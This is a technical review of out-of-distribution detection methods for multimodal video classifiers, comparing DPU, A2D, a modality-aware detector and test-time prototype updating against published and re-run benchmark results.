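Most of the gains are small. The energy score improves by an average of 1.4 points over the four datasets. The largest gain in the table is for the Mahalanobis distance on HMDB51, where A2D had given worse results than ordinary training. This fits the aim of making classes more compact, since the Mahalanobis distance assumes compact classes. But on Kinetics, it still accepts 89% of the unknown clips.

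Not all 36 comparisons are independent. DPU's results with ReAct and ASH are identical to two decimal places in FPR95, AUROC and accuracy on all four datasets. On HMDB51, for example, both have an FPR95 of 35.08%, an AUROC of 89.51% and an accuracy of 92.16%. ReAct limits large activations and ASH removes small ones, so identical results are very unlikely if both worked as intended. With A2D and NP-Mix, the ReAct and ASH results differed on all four datasets.

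DPU's ReAct and ASH figures also match its energy score figures to within 0.01 points, except on the kitchen clips. This could be because both methods reduce to the energy score if they leave the activations unchanged, or because of a copying error. On the kitchen clips, DPU has an FPR95 of 71.5% with either method, worse than A2D with NP-Mix, which has 66.6% with ReAct and 66.2% with ASH. Excluding ReAct and ASH, DPU has the better FPR95 in 22 of 28 comparisons.

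One baseline figure appears to be an error that favours DPU. Li and colleagues give A2D with NP-Mix an AUROC of 92.28% for GEN on UCF101, but Dong and colleagues reported 98.28%. DPU's 98.41% is therefore a gain of about 0.1 points instead of 6.1.

The original far-OOD gains are much larger. With HMDB51 as the known data, average FPR95 with ViM fell from 11.8% to 8.3%. With Kinetics-600 as the known data, it fell from 54.5% to 38.5%, mostly because FPR95 on unknown UCF101 clips dropped from 66.3% to 16.9%. Li and colleagues describe the 16.9% as a 76% reduction from the 70.7% obtained with ordinary training.

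Dynamic Prototype Updating also worsened some far-OOD results. With Kinetics-600 as the known dataset, GEN's FPR95 on HAC rose from 42.0% to 49.1%. With HMDB51 known and Kinetics unknown, ASH's FPR95 improved slightly, from 27.8% with A2D and NP-Mix to 26.5%, but its AUROC fell from 93.2% to 86.6%, below the 87.8% from ordinary training.

Adding sound to the Kinetics near-OOD test gave similarly mixed results. FPR95 improved from 63.8% to 62.6% for energy and from 63.6% to 61.0% for GEN, but worsened from 61.2% to 62.6% for ASH.

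### Which part of DPU helps?

Li and colleagues compared DPU with four fixed weights, using the Mahalanobis distance. DPU's FPR95 was only 0.3 points lower than the best fixed weight's on UCF101. It was 3.2 points lower on Kinetics-600, but none of the versions is useful there.

The compared methods may also differ in more than the weight. The UCF101 result for a fixed weight of 0.5 and the Kinetics result for a fixed weight of 0.1 exactly match the published results for A2D with NP-Mix in FPR95, AUROC and accuracy. If these rows come from A2D with NP-Mix, they lack DPU's contrastive training and its prototype outliers, and either could explain DPU's lead. The Kinetics match is also odd because Dong and colleagues report using a weight of 0.5, not 0.1.

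Li and colleagues also compared their contrastive step, which has a margin and a variance penalty, with a standard contrastive loss on UCF101 and Kinetics-600, using the softmax score. They report that theirs did better, which supports this part of the method. Contrastive training also helped without any prototypes in Dong and colleagues' HMDB51 test, so it could account for a good part of DPU's gain.

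Neither comparison isolates the effect of updating prototypes dynamically. That would require comparing DPU with a version that uses ordinary moving averages as prototypes and is otherwise identical. To support the claim about variable classes, the results would also have to show larger gains for classes with more spread.

### Does uniform pressure lower accuracy?

The published accuracies for video and flow, in percent, give little support to Li and colleagues' claim that uniform pressure lowers accuracy.

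| Test | Ordinary training | A2D | A2D and NP-Mix | DPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51, near-OOD | 89.32 | 90.63 | 89.98 | 92.16 |
| UCF101, near-OOD | 99.22 | 99.61 | 99.71 | 99.81 |
| Kinetics-600, near-OOD | 80.11 | 79.50 | 80.52 | 81.07 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, near-OOD | 71.46 | 71.46 | 71.64 | 72.39 |
| HMDB51, far-OOD | 87.23 | – | 86.89 | 87.34 |
| Kinetics-600, far-OOD | 73.14 | – | 73.67 | 76.74 |

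The case study uses the HMDB51 far-OOD test, the only one of the six tests in which A2D with NP-Mix is less accurate than ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, A2D with NP-Mix classifies about three fewer clips correctly, and DPU classifies about one more. In the near-OOD test on the same dataset, A2D alone raises accuracy from 89.32% to 90.63%, a difference of six clips if the test set has 459.

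Other results support the objection somewhat better. A2D alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on Kinetics, and A2D with NP-Mix also lowered it on the kitchen clips with sound. But each result comes from a single training run, and chance can produce changes of this size. Doorenbos and colleagues trained A2D with NP-Mix three times on the HMDB51 near-OOD split and got an average accuracy of 91.1%, 1.1 points above the published figure.

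DPU has the highest accuracy in every row of the table, but its near-OOD advantage over A2D with NP-Mix disappeared when Doorenbos and colleagues retrained both methods. After retraining, DPU averaged 90.8% on HMDB51 and 71.6% on the kitchen clips, compared with 91.1% and 72.5% for A2D with NP-Mix. The two methods tied on UCF101 and Kinetics-600.

### The 2026 re-run

Doorenbos and colleagues trained DPU from its official code with three random seeds. They did the same for A2D with NP-Mix, except in the far-OOD test with Kinetics-600 as the known dataset, where they copied the published A2D figures. The table shows average FPR95 in percent, and each row uses the same score for both methods.

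| Test | Score | A2D and NP-Mix, original | DPU, original | A2D and NP-Mix, re-run | DPU, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD, HMDB51 known | ViM | 11.8 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| Far-OOD, HMDB51 known | Mahalanobis | 14.3 | – | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 known | GEN | 50.2 | 47.1 | – | 45.9 |
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 known | k-nearest neighbours | 55.8 | 43.7 | – | 48.3 |
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 known | ViM | 54.5 | 38.5 | – | 48.3 |
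| Near-OOD, four datasets | k-nearest neighbours | 46.0 | 45.8 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Near-OOD, four datasets | ViM | 42.6 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 44.8 |

DPU's far-OOD advantage largely remains. With HMDB51 known and ViM as the score, its lead narrowed from 3.5 to 2.1 points, and it did better than A2D on three of the four unknown datasets. With Kinetics-600 known, its lead was 4 to 8 points depending on the score, though these comparisons compare new DPU runs with single A2D runs from another paper. A2D did better in some cases, such as GEN on HAC, where its FPR95 was 42.0% and DPU's was 46.6%.

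The re-run did not reproduce two of the most striking original results. With HMDB51 known and Kinetics-600 unknown, Li and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 0.01% with ViM, meaning that about one unknown clip in 10,000 was accepted as known. ViM was the best hybrid score in the re-run, but its FPR95 was 8.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. With Kinetics-600 known and UCF101 unknown, ViM's FPR95 was 16.9% in the original and 59.2% in the re-run.

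Different pretraining could explain the first discrepancy. Li and colleagues report using Kinetics-600 weights, whose training data overlaps more with the "unknown" Kinetics actions than that of the Kinetics-400 weights used in the re-run.

Pretraining on Kinetics-600 explains the discrepancy on UCF101 less easily. It would have taught the extractor all the known classes, which should help against every unknown dataset. But with HMDB51 unknown, the original and the re-run nearly agree (60.8% and 59.7%), and on kitchen clips the re-run is better (29.7% and 25.6%).

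Doorenbos and colleagues describe their results as very similar to the published ones, and the averages they compare are close. With HMDB51 as the known dataset, DPU's average FPR95 with GEN was 17.1% in the original and 16.9% in the re-run. The individual results differ considerably, however. FPR95 rose from 7.2% to 19.3% on unknown Kinetics clips and fell from 36.4% to 27.2% on UCF101. They also compared only scores based on probabilities or logits, which leaves out the two large ViM discrepancies.

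The comparison also uses the best score in each category for each test, and that score sometimes differs between A2D and DPU. In the HMDB51 far-OOD test, for example, the best probability-and-logit score is energy for A2D (23.0%) and GEN for DPU (16.9%). The 6.1-point difference therefore combines the effects of training and the choice of score.

In the re-run, DPU gave no average benefit for new actions from the same dataset. With the best probability-based scores, FPR95 averaged 44.4% for A2D and 45.0% for DPU, whereas the published figures slightly favored DPU (43.0% for A2D and 41.8% for DPU). DPU did slightly better on HMDB51, but its FPR95 on the kitchen clips was 70.7%, up from the published 63.8%.

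If adapting the pressure to each clip had helped the network handle variable classes, for example by distinguishing an unusual runner from someone doing a new action, near-OOD detection should have improved too. An advantage limited to unknowns from other datasets could also come from features that respond more strongly to differences in recording conditions.

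## Why do detectors that catch far unknowns miss near ones?

Like Dynamic Prototype Updating (DPU), some detection scores do well on clips from other datasets but not on new actions from the same dataset. Doorenbos and colleagues trained networks with Agree-to-Disagree (A2D) on video, optical flow and sound from four of the actions in EPIC-Kitchens. They tested several scores on the other four actions (near-OOD) and on Kinetics clips (far-OOD). The figures are AUROC percentages.

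| Score | Near | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability or logit score | 73.3 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| Feature score | 65.8 | 87.5 | 76.6 |
| Hybrid score | 52.0 | 98.0 | 75.0 |
| Modality-aware detector | 65.5 | 98.0 | 81.8 |

The hybrid score combines features and logits, as ViM does. It separates kitchen clips from Kinetics clips almost perfectly but performs close to chance on new kitchen actions. Doorenbos and colleagues' modality-aware detector does as well on Kinetics clips and better on new kitchen actions, though it still trails the probability score by 7.8 points on the latter.

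### Where the unknowns fall

Clips of a new kitchen action share the person, room and head-mounted camera with the known clips, so their features tend to stay within the region of known features. The main sign of something new is then weak or conflicting evidence for the known classes. A Kinetics clip has a different camera and setting, so its features tend to fall outside that region. It can still produce a high logit, because the classifier uses only cues that separate the four known actions.

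A distance score measures how far a feature lies from the region of known data, while a probability score measures the evidence for a class, so they fail on different inputs. The distance score accepts a new kitchen action as known because the kitchen is familiar, and the probability score accepts a YouTube clip that happens to resemble the known class "open".

It may seem odd that a hybrid score, which includes the logits, does worse on near unknowns than the logits alone. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the class evidence has a standard deviation of 1 in every group of clips and averages 1 unit higher for known clips than for unknown ones. The distance has a standard deviation of 3. Its average is the same for known clips and near unknowns but 8 units larger for far unknowns. If both quantities are normally distributed and independent, subtracting the distance from the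 class evidence gives these AUROCs:

| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Class evidence alone | 76% | 76% |
| With the distance at full weight | 59% | 98% |
| With the distance at one third of that weight | 69% | 97% |

For near unknowns, the distance is only noise, and at full weight it masks the class evidence. Reducing its weight makes detection of far unknowns only slightly worse, but detection of near unknowns is best when the weight is zero.

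Image results show the same pattern on some networks. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares scores on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. The energy score had an average AUROC across datasets of 79.8% on near unknowns and 80.5% on far ones, while a normalised Mahalanobis distance had 73.2% and 83.8%. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, however, the Mahalanobis distance beat energy on both near unknowns (88.0% against 82.1%) and far ones. The trade-off is a tendency that depends on the features and on what the benchmark counts as near.

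CORE splits each feature into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a residual at right angles to it. It then adds the energy score to a score for how closely the residual matches the usual direction for that class. Yang and colleagues report the correlation between the two scores in two tests, where it was only 0.30 and 0.40. Over five networks, the sum averaged 84.9%, compared with 80.6% for energy alone and 81.3% for the residual score alone. Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores make nearly independent errors because the two parts are at right angles, but energy also uses the weight vectors of the other classes, which can overlap with the residual. They acknowledge that the residual score weakens on very close unknowns.

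Combining scores doesn't always help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that adding the Mahalanobis distance to the softmax probability improved detection of texture images on some networks but gave no clear advantage on two other sets of unknowns. If the features of known and unknown inputs overlap completely, the logits can't separate them either, because the network computes the logits from those features.

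### Comparing the joint prediction with its parts

The modality-aware detector works on an already trained network with a classifier for each modality and a joint classifier. For each class c, it uses known validation clips to fit a linear formula that predicts the joint logit from the separate ones:

ẑ_c = a_c·z_c(video) + b_c·z_c(flow) + k_c.

On a new clip, the detector compares this prediction with the joint classifier's actual output z:

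s(x) = ‖softmax(ẑ) − softmax(z)‖.

The close fit on known HMDB51 clips (a correlation of 0.998) also holds on the other three known datasets. Much of the fit probably comes from the architecture. If the joint classifier is a single linear layer on the joined features, each of its logits is the sum of a video term and a flow term. The fit then only requires the joint classifier to map each modality's feature to logits in much the same way as the separate classifier does. Training encourages this on known clips, but nothing enforces it for unusual features. The correlation was lower, at 0.92 to 0.98, in networks that mix the modalities earlier through attention.

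The error s differs from disagreement between modalities. Even if video and flow conflict sharply on a known clip, s stays small as long as the joint classifier resolves the conflict in its usual way.

The detector also measures a distance in the joined feature h, after normalisation. It finds the directions in which the training features vary least, keeping those that together explain less than 0.5% of the total variance, and computes

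r(x) = √( Σ_j (q_j·(h − μ))² / λ_j ).

Here μ is the mean of all the training features, q_j is one of the low-variance directions and λ_j is the variance along it. Features of known classes vary little in these directions, so even a small deviation counts heavily.

Finally, the detector rescales both quantities to match the highest logits of the known validation clips. If those logits have mean m and standard deviation d, then

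s′ = 0.4·(m + d·t_s) and r′ = 1.25·(m + d·t_r),

where t_s and t_r are the numbers of standard deviations by which s and r exceed their averages on known clips. The detector treats s′ and r′ as two logits for "unknown" and computes their share of the softmax. Ranking clips by that share is the same as ranking them by

S(x) = log Σ exp(z_c) − log(exp(s′) + exp(r′)),

with a higher score meaning more likely known. This is the energy score minus a penalty, similar in form to ViM.

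Suppose the classes are running, skipping and eating, and the fitted formula for every class is 0.6 times the video logit plus 0.5 times the flow logit. The highest known logits have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and s has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on known clips. The table gives the logits in class order. "Disagreement" is the L1 distance between the video and flow predictions.

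| Clip | Video | Flow | Joint, predicted | Joint, actual | Disagreement | s | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner filmed from the side | 8, 2, 0 | 6, 2, 0 | 7.8, 2.2, 0 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| Runner followed by the camera | 9, 1, 0 | 2, 4, 0 | 6.4, 2.6, 0 | 6.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.76 | 0.01 | −1.0 |
| Swimmer (near unknown) | 1, 0, 6 | 6, 2, 0 | 3.6, 1, 3.6 | 5, 1, 2 | 1.98 | 0.63 | −2.9 |
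| Dishwashing (far unknown) | 8, 2, 0 | 6, 2, 0 | 7.8, 2.2, 0 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −7.0 |

The dishwashing clip has the same logits as the ordinary runner, so no score based on logits alone could reject it and keep the runner. In the example, its feature distance is three standard deviations above the known average, which lowers its score sharply. The other three clips have average feature distances. The swimmer's score drops mostly because its joint logits are low, and it would still be −2.4 without s.

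The error s has so little effect here because of the 0.4 and 1.25. On a typical known clip, r′ is 7.5 and s′ is 2.4, so r contributes about 160 times as much as s to the penalty before the logarithm. To contribute as much as a typical r, s would need to be more than six standard deviations above its average.

### Main results

Doorenbos and colleagues applied the detector to networks trained with DPU, using the same settings in every test, and compared it with A2D, DPU and Feature Mixing. Picking the best standard score in each category favours A2D and DPU, because the choice uses the test results. The table shows average results for video and flow.

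| Test | Best other FPR95 | Modality-aware FPR95 | Best other AUROC | Modality-aware AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 known | 45.9% | 39.7% | 86.0% | 89.1% |
| Far-OOD, HMDB51 known | 11.1% | 10.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Near-OOD, four datasets | 44.4% | 43.1% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

The only large gain is on far unknowns with Kinetics-600 as the known data. Most of it comes from UCF101 clips, where FPR95 fell from 52.6% to 37.6%. Other methods had a lower FPR95 on kitchen clips and HAC. The near-OOD gain is small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.0 points on HMDB51. On Kinetics, A2D with GEN was better (61.2% against 63.0%).

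The same pattern appeared when Doorenbos and colleagues replaced the joint classifier with attention layers. With Kinetics-600 as the known data, the detector beat the best standard score by 5.2 to 5.8 points on far unknowns but by only 1.3 to 2.1 points on near ones.

Two clips illustrate the difficulty of near unknowns. The detector confidently accepted a clip from the unknown class "sword", filmed in a gym. "Draw sword" was a known class, and known clips of people dribbling a ball can also be set in a gym. The detector also rejected an unusual clip of the known action "pour". Using the standard scores led to the same two mistakes.

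### What each part contributes

Doorenbos and colleagues also tested the three parts separately and together, with Kinetics-600 as the known dataset. The near unknowns were new Kinetics actions, and the far ones came from HAC.

| Parts used | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Modality error s | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| Feature distance r | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Joint logits (energy) | 64.8% | 46.8% |
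| s and r | 68.4% | 45.9% |
| s and logits | 64.6% | 47.5% |
| r and logits | 64.8% | 41.7% |
| All three | 64.0% | 41.6% |

The feature distance is the weakest component on near unknowns, as expected if near unknowns stay inside the known region, but adding it to the logits brings nearly all the improvement on far unknowns. The modality error is the best single component on near unknowns, but adding it to the other two improves FPR95 by only 0.8 points on near unknowns and 0.1 on far ones. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that every component is important. Their figures support this for the logits and the feature distance, but the 0.1-point gain from the modality error is well within the variation between runs. The detector's advantage over older scores therefore seems to come mainly from how it measures and weights the feature distance, not from comparing modalities.

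Disagreement alone is a weaker score than the error s. Doorenbos and colleagues measured the distance between the video and flow predictions, both with and without the predicted class. Compared with these distances, s had a lower FPR95, by 9.9 points on near unknowns from Kinetics and 16.0 points on far unknowns from HMDB51, even though A2D trains the modalities to disagree in a similar way. One reason may be that varied classes contain many clips, like the runner followed by a camera, that are clear in one modality and misleading in another. A score based on disagreement would reject them.

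More modalities did help on far unknowns. These results use the kitchen clips as the known data and Kinetics as the unknown.

| Modalities | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 15.4% | 97.0% |
| Flow | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Sound | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Video and flow | 12.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 10.8% | 98.0% |

Sound is weak alone but improves the combination by 2 points. The published results don't include the same comparison for new kitchen actions. That comparison would show whether extra modalities help the detector recognise a new action or mainly a different recording. With all three modalities, the detector's FPR95 was 10.8% on far unknowns and averaged 41.6% over the near and far tests. This implies about 72% on near unknowns, so the detector still accepts most clips of new kitchen actions.

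### Low-variance directions and varied classes

*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2021) introduced the idea of relying on low-variance directions. It proposes that what stays constant across the training data defines what is normal, and that whatever varies is irrelevant. For example, if every training image shows a white shape on a black background but the number of sides varies, a red shape is abnormal, while a shape with a new number of sides still counts as normal. In four image tests, the detector reached nearly full performance using only the lowest-variance directions that together explained about 3% of the variance. When it started from the highest-variance directions, it needed enough of them to explain more than 80%.

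This partly helps when a known class is varied. If running clips differ widely in speed and viewpoint, those directions have high variance and differences in them add little to the distance, so the detector does not flag a runner seen from an unusual angle. But it also misses a new action that differs from the known ones mainly in speed.

Doorenbos and colleagues (2021) tested a related prediction by increasing the number of CIFAR-10 classes in the training set while keeping the total number of images constant. New object classes became harder to detect, but the Mahalanobis distance continued to detect house numbers and handwritten digits. They consider this correct behaviour for a detector without class labels, since a new object differs from the training images no more than those images differ from one another. The same behaviour is a failure on near unknowns under the class rule of the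 video benchmarks.

The variance is also pooled over all classes, so it may not reflect the variety within a single class. Suppose a direction has a standard deviation of 2 among running clips and 0.2 in every other class, and all the class means are equal. If running is one of four equally common classes, the pooled standard deviation is about 1.0, so a running clip 2 units from the mean is two standard deviations out. If running is one of 129 classes, as in the Kinetics near-OOD test, the pooled standard deviation is 0.27, so the same clip is 7.5 standard deviations out and would probably raise a false alarm. A detector that relies on low-variance directions can therefore accept variety that many classes share but wrongly flag clips from a class that varies in a way the others don't.

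Near unknowns can differ from known inputs mainly along high-variance directions. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) broke the Mahalanobis distance down by direction for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. The unknown images were clearly further away than known images along the 120 directions with the highest variance, but similar to them along the rest. Those many uninformative directions also count towards the total distance, and together they obscured the difference.

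Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a distance that ignores class labels:

relative distance to class c = MD_c(h) − MD₀(h).

Ren and colleagues subtract MD₀ from MD_c, where MD_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, and MD₀ is the same distance computed with one mean and one covariance for the whole training set. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two terms nearly cancel. The subtraction raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. The modality-aware detector's feature distance, before its square root is taken, is the low-variance part of MD₀, so that detector penalises what Ren and colleagues remove. Both choices make sense, because the modality-aware detector is meant for far unknowns and the subtraction for near ones. The subtraction doesn't always help. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100, the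 ordinary distance did slightly better (94.4% against 93.1%).

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found another possible drawback of down-weighting high-variance directions. They tested 40 detectors on images with unfamiliar objects, such as ink marks on photographs of skin lesions. Most detectors did worse when the mark's colour differed from the lesion's. On the skin photographs, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based scores and 1.5 points for confidence-based scores. Differences in colour lay mostly along high-variance directions, which could explain why a Mahalanobis distance gives them little weight. This explanation is incomplete, because Anthony and colleagues reduced the gap by removing five colour-sensitive directions, which gives them no weight at all.

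Unusual training examples can also make distance scores worse at detecting near unknowns. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that extreme training features are closer, on average, to near unknowns than to other known images. A near unknown can therefore pass as known because it resembles one odd training example. They limit each entry of the stored training features to a range around its mean, which lowered the FPR95 of k-nearest neighbours by 5.7 points on one set of near unknowns. In a varied class, however, the extreme examples may be valid but unusual members, such as treadmill runners in a running class. Moving their stored features towards the centre could make the detector reject new treadmill clips.

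### Choosing a detector for each dataset

A system can also choose the best score for each dataset instead of combining several. *M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with nine standard scores. It describes each pair of training and test sets by their average video and flow characteristics, including SlowFast features, colourfulness and amount of motion. A model made of decision trees, trained on the scores' results on earlier datasets, then predicts how well each score will do on the new one, and the system uses the score with the highest prediction. This requires no labels for the new test set, but it requires a sample of the test clips, including the unknown ones.

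On 12 test pairs from MultiOOD, M3OOD's choices ranked better on average than those of ten other selection methods. The difference was statistically significant for all but two of them, which also learn from past results. Each prediction relied on only 7 to 10 earlier pairs, and some test datasets had already appeared in training as unknowns.

Ranks can also make small differences look important. In the near-OOD test on Kinetics, M3OOD chose ViM, which had an AUROC of 75.5%, when the best score reached 76.2%. In the results that Qin and colleagues list for all nine scores, always using ViM gives an average of 88.5% over the 12 pairs, only 1.4 points below the 89.9% of a perfect selector. However, nobody could have known in advance that ViM was the best fixed choice.

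Selecting a detector with M3OOD saves less computing time than Qin and colleagues suggest. They compare about 27 minutes for M3OOD on HMDB51 with roughly 80 minutes for training a network, but all nine scores use the same trained network, which the user has to train anyway. Computing all nine scores then takes little time. The main obstacle to comparing them is the lack of labelled unknown clips.

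In the three-modality kitchen results, choosing one score works better than combining scores if the operator knows which kind of unknown to expect. The probability score is best when every unknown is a new kitchen action, at 73.3%, and the hybrid score reaches 98.0% when every unknown comes from elsewhere. Choosing correctly in both cases averages 85.7%, compared with 81.8% for the combined, modality-aware detector. But M3OOD chooses one score for a whole dataset, not for each clip. If a camera records equal numbers of both kinds of unknown, the best single standard score averages 76.6%, clearly worse than the modality-aware detector.

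Choosing also requires some knowledge of the unknowns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that using only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that suited one set of unknown images worsened detection of others. M3OOD also depends on the kind of unknown, because it needs past datasets similar to the new one. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to have M3OOD make no selection when it has no similar dataset.

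## Can class prototypes be updated while the detector runs?

Most of the detectors described so far fix their class means and stored features before use, so they can't adjust when a known class looks different from its training examples. If the training clips for "running" mostly show tracks but the camera hangs in a gym, the running prototype stays in the wrong place however many treadmill clips arrive. Test-time adaptation can use those unlabelled clips to move the prototype.

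### The update loop

For each clip, the detector:

1. computes a feature h and a score from the current prototypes
2. decides whether the clip is safely known, often by a stricter rule than the one for accepting it
3. assigns the clip to a class, usually the one the classifier predicts
4. moves that class's prototype μ towards h
5. scores the next clip with the new prototype.

A common way to update the prototype μ is μ ← μ + a(h − μ), where h is the feature of the newly accepted clip and a is the step size. If a is 1/n for the n-th accepted clip, μ is the mean of all accepted clips and soon hardly moves. If a stays at 0.1, a clip's weight falls to a tenth of its initial value after 22 more updates. A third option is to average only the latest 100 accepted features, so older clips have no effect.

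Nobody supplies labels during use, so steps 2 and 3 depend on the model's own outputs. A mistake in either step affects the scores of later clips.

### PROTON

*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to medical images. It starts from a vision-language model, whose image and text networks are trained to give an image and its description similar vectors. The vector for a class name serves as a text prototype, so the detector needs no labelled images. The usual text score, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the class names and takes the highest probability.

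PROTON adds a queue of up to 100 image features for each class. If the highest probability is at least 0.7, the image's feature joins the queue of the predicted class, and the oldest feature drops out if the queue is full. The prototype μ_c is the mean of the queue, rescaled to length one. Once every class has at least five features, the score is

S(x) = α·max_c p_c − (1 − α)·(1 − max_c h·μ_c).

Until then, PROTON uses the text score alone. The weight α depends on v, the variance of all the text scores so far:

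α = 0.7 − 0.4·σ(100·(v − 0.02)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The weight is 0.65 when v is 0, 0.50 when v is 0.02 and 0.32 when v is 0.05, so the image prototypes count for more as the text scores become more varied. PROTON updates v from a few running totals and doesn't need to store old scores.

Das and colleagues tested PROTON on retinal photographs, with healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the known classes. The figures are AUROC percentages.

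| Images to reject | Text score | PROTON |
|---|---|---|
| Two other eye diseases | 53.9 | 62.7 |
| Retinas taken with an ultra-wide-field camera | 42.4 | 66.3 |
| Everyday photographs | 76.4 | 84.5 |

The other eye diseases come from the same dataset as the known classes, so they are near-OOD in the sense used for video. PROTON improves their detection, but it is still poor. The largest gain is on wide-field images, which show the same conditions as the ordinary photographs. The video benchmarks define OOD by class, so under their rule rejecting these images would be a false alarm.

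Most of the wide-field gain comes from adding prototypes at a fixed weight, which raised AUROC from 42.4% to 57.9%. The adaptive weight raised it to 62.7% and the confidence gate to 66.3%, but other results in the paper cast doubt on both steps. With two classes, the highest probability can't be below 0.5, so a gate of 0.5 admits every image and should give the same result as no gate. Das and colleagues report 66.2% with that gate and 62.7% without one.

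The adaptive weight, α, has a similar problem. Text scores between 0.5 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.0625, so when Das and colleagues raised the reference variance from 0.02 to 0.08, α could only vary between 0.64 and 0.70. Average AUROC over the three kinds of image stayed between 69.8% and 71.2% for every reference value they tried, so a nearly constant weight did almost as well.

Their explanation for the weight is also incomplete. They expect wide-field images to raise the variance of the text scores, but these images get text scores similar to those of known images. Mixing two groups with similar scores adds little variance unless one group's scores are more spread out. Unknown images whose text scores differ clearly from those of known images should raise the variance more.

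Two detectors that store labelled training features did slightly better than PROTON on the wide-field images, with an AUROC of 70.8% for k-nearest neighbours and 68.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. Labelled training clips are usually available for video networks, so prototypes built while the detector runs may help them less.

### Correcting text prototypes

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that text prototypes start in the wrong place. For each class, the prototype that would best classify a set of labelled images is a weighted sum of image features, with positive weights for its own class and negative weights for the others, so it lies in the space that the image features span. A text prototype can have a component outside that space. If the component inside has length ℓ, the squared distance between the text prototype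 and the best one is at least 2(1 − ℓ), or 0.4 when ℓ = 0.8.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound, which doesn't show that text prototypes detect badly. The bound is zero if the image features span the whole space, as those of a large, varied collection may. Also, the part of a text prototype outside the span of the image features is at right angles to every image feature in the set, so it contributes nothing to their similarities with the prototype.

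The method starts each prototype at its text position. When an image passes the gate, let p_c be the text model's probability for class c and q_c the probability from the current prototypes. Working out the gradient of the training loss gives the update

μ_c ← normalise(μ_c + (η/κ)·(p_c − q_c)·h), with η = 0.1/√n and κ = 0.05,

where n is the number of images accepted so far. If the text model gives "running" a probability of 0.9 and the current prototypes give it 0.6, the running prototype moves towards the image. Prototypes of classes that currently get too much probability move away. The factor η/κ is 2 for the first accepted image, 0.2 for the hundredth and 0.02 for the ten-thousandth. (One printed version of the rule divides by η, which would make the steps grow, but the appendix and the convergence proof multiply by it.)

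The proof is meant to show that the prototypes' average loss approaches that of the best fixed prototypes. Both losses use the text model's predictions as labels, so the prototypes could learn the text model's mistakes even if the proof were correct. The proof wrongly assumes that rescaling a vector to length one never moves it further from another vector of length one. For example, (0.1, 0) is about 1.0 from (0, 1), but rescaling it to (1, 0) increases the distance to about 1.4.

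For the gate, the method adds 10,000 words unrelated to the known classes to the softmax. An image is safely known if the known class names get at least 95% of the probability. If they get 5% or less, the image updates a separate set of prototypes for unknowns, and images in between change nothing. (Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, update only the prototypes for unknowns and build those for known classes from training data.)

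The table shows FPR95 on image benchmarks, before and after the updates. "Near" and "far" follow the image definitions in OpenOOD.

| Known data | Near, fixed text | Near, updated | Far, fixed text | Far, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5% | 52.9% | 23.7% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.8% | 16.4% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 22.0% |

These are large gains on both kinds of unknown, but they come from updating the known and unknown prototypes together. Hu, Peng and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the known class names and moves only their prototypes. On ImageNet with four sets of images from other sources, this lowered the average FPR95 from 43.9% to 30.5% and raised the average AUROC from 90.8% to 92.1%, though AUROC fell from 90.3% to 88.6% on one of the four, a set of scenes. They give no near-OOD results for this version, so it is unclear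 how much moving the known prototypes alone helps with similar new classes.

### Unknowns that enter a prototype

Suppose the queue for running holds 20 features. Sixteen come from runners and average to the true class mean, and four come from swimmers and lie 10 units from that mean in the same direction. The prototype is the mean of all 20, so it moves (4/20) × 10 = 2 units towards the swimmers. The next swimmer is then only 8 units from the prototype, while a runner 3 units from the true mean on the opposite side is now 5 units from the prototype.

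Swimming clips don't have to be common for this to happen. Suppose there are 1,000 clips, with 90 from each of ten known classes and 100 of swimming. If the gate admits 80% of the clips from each known class and 18% of the swimming clips, and the classifier labels all the admitted swimming clips "running", the running queue receives features from 72 running clips and 18 swimming clips. One feature in five again comes from a swimming clip, although swimming makes up only a tenth of all the clips.

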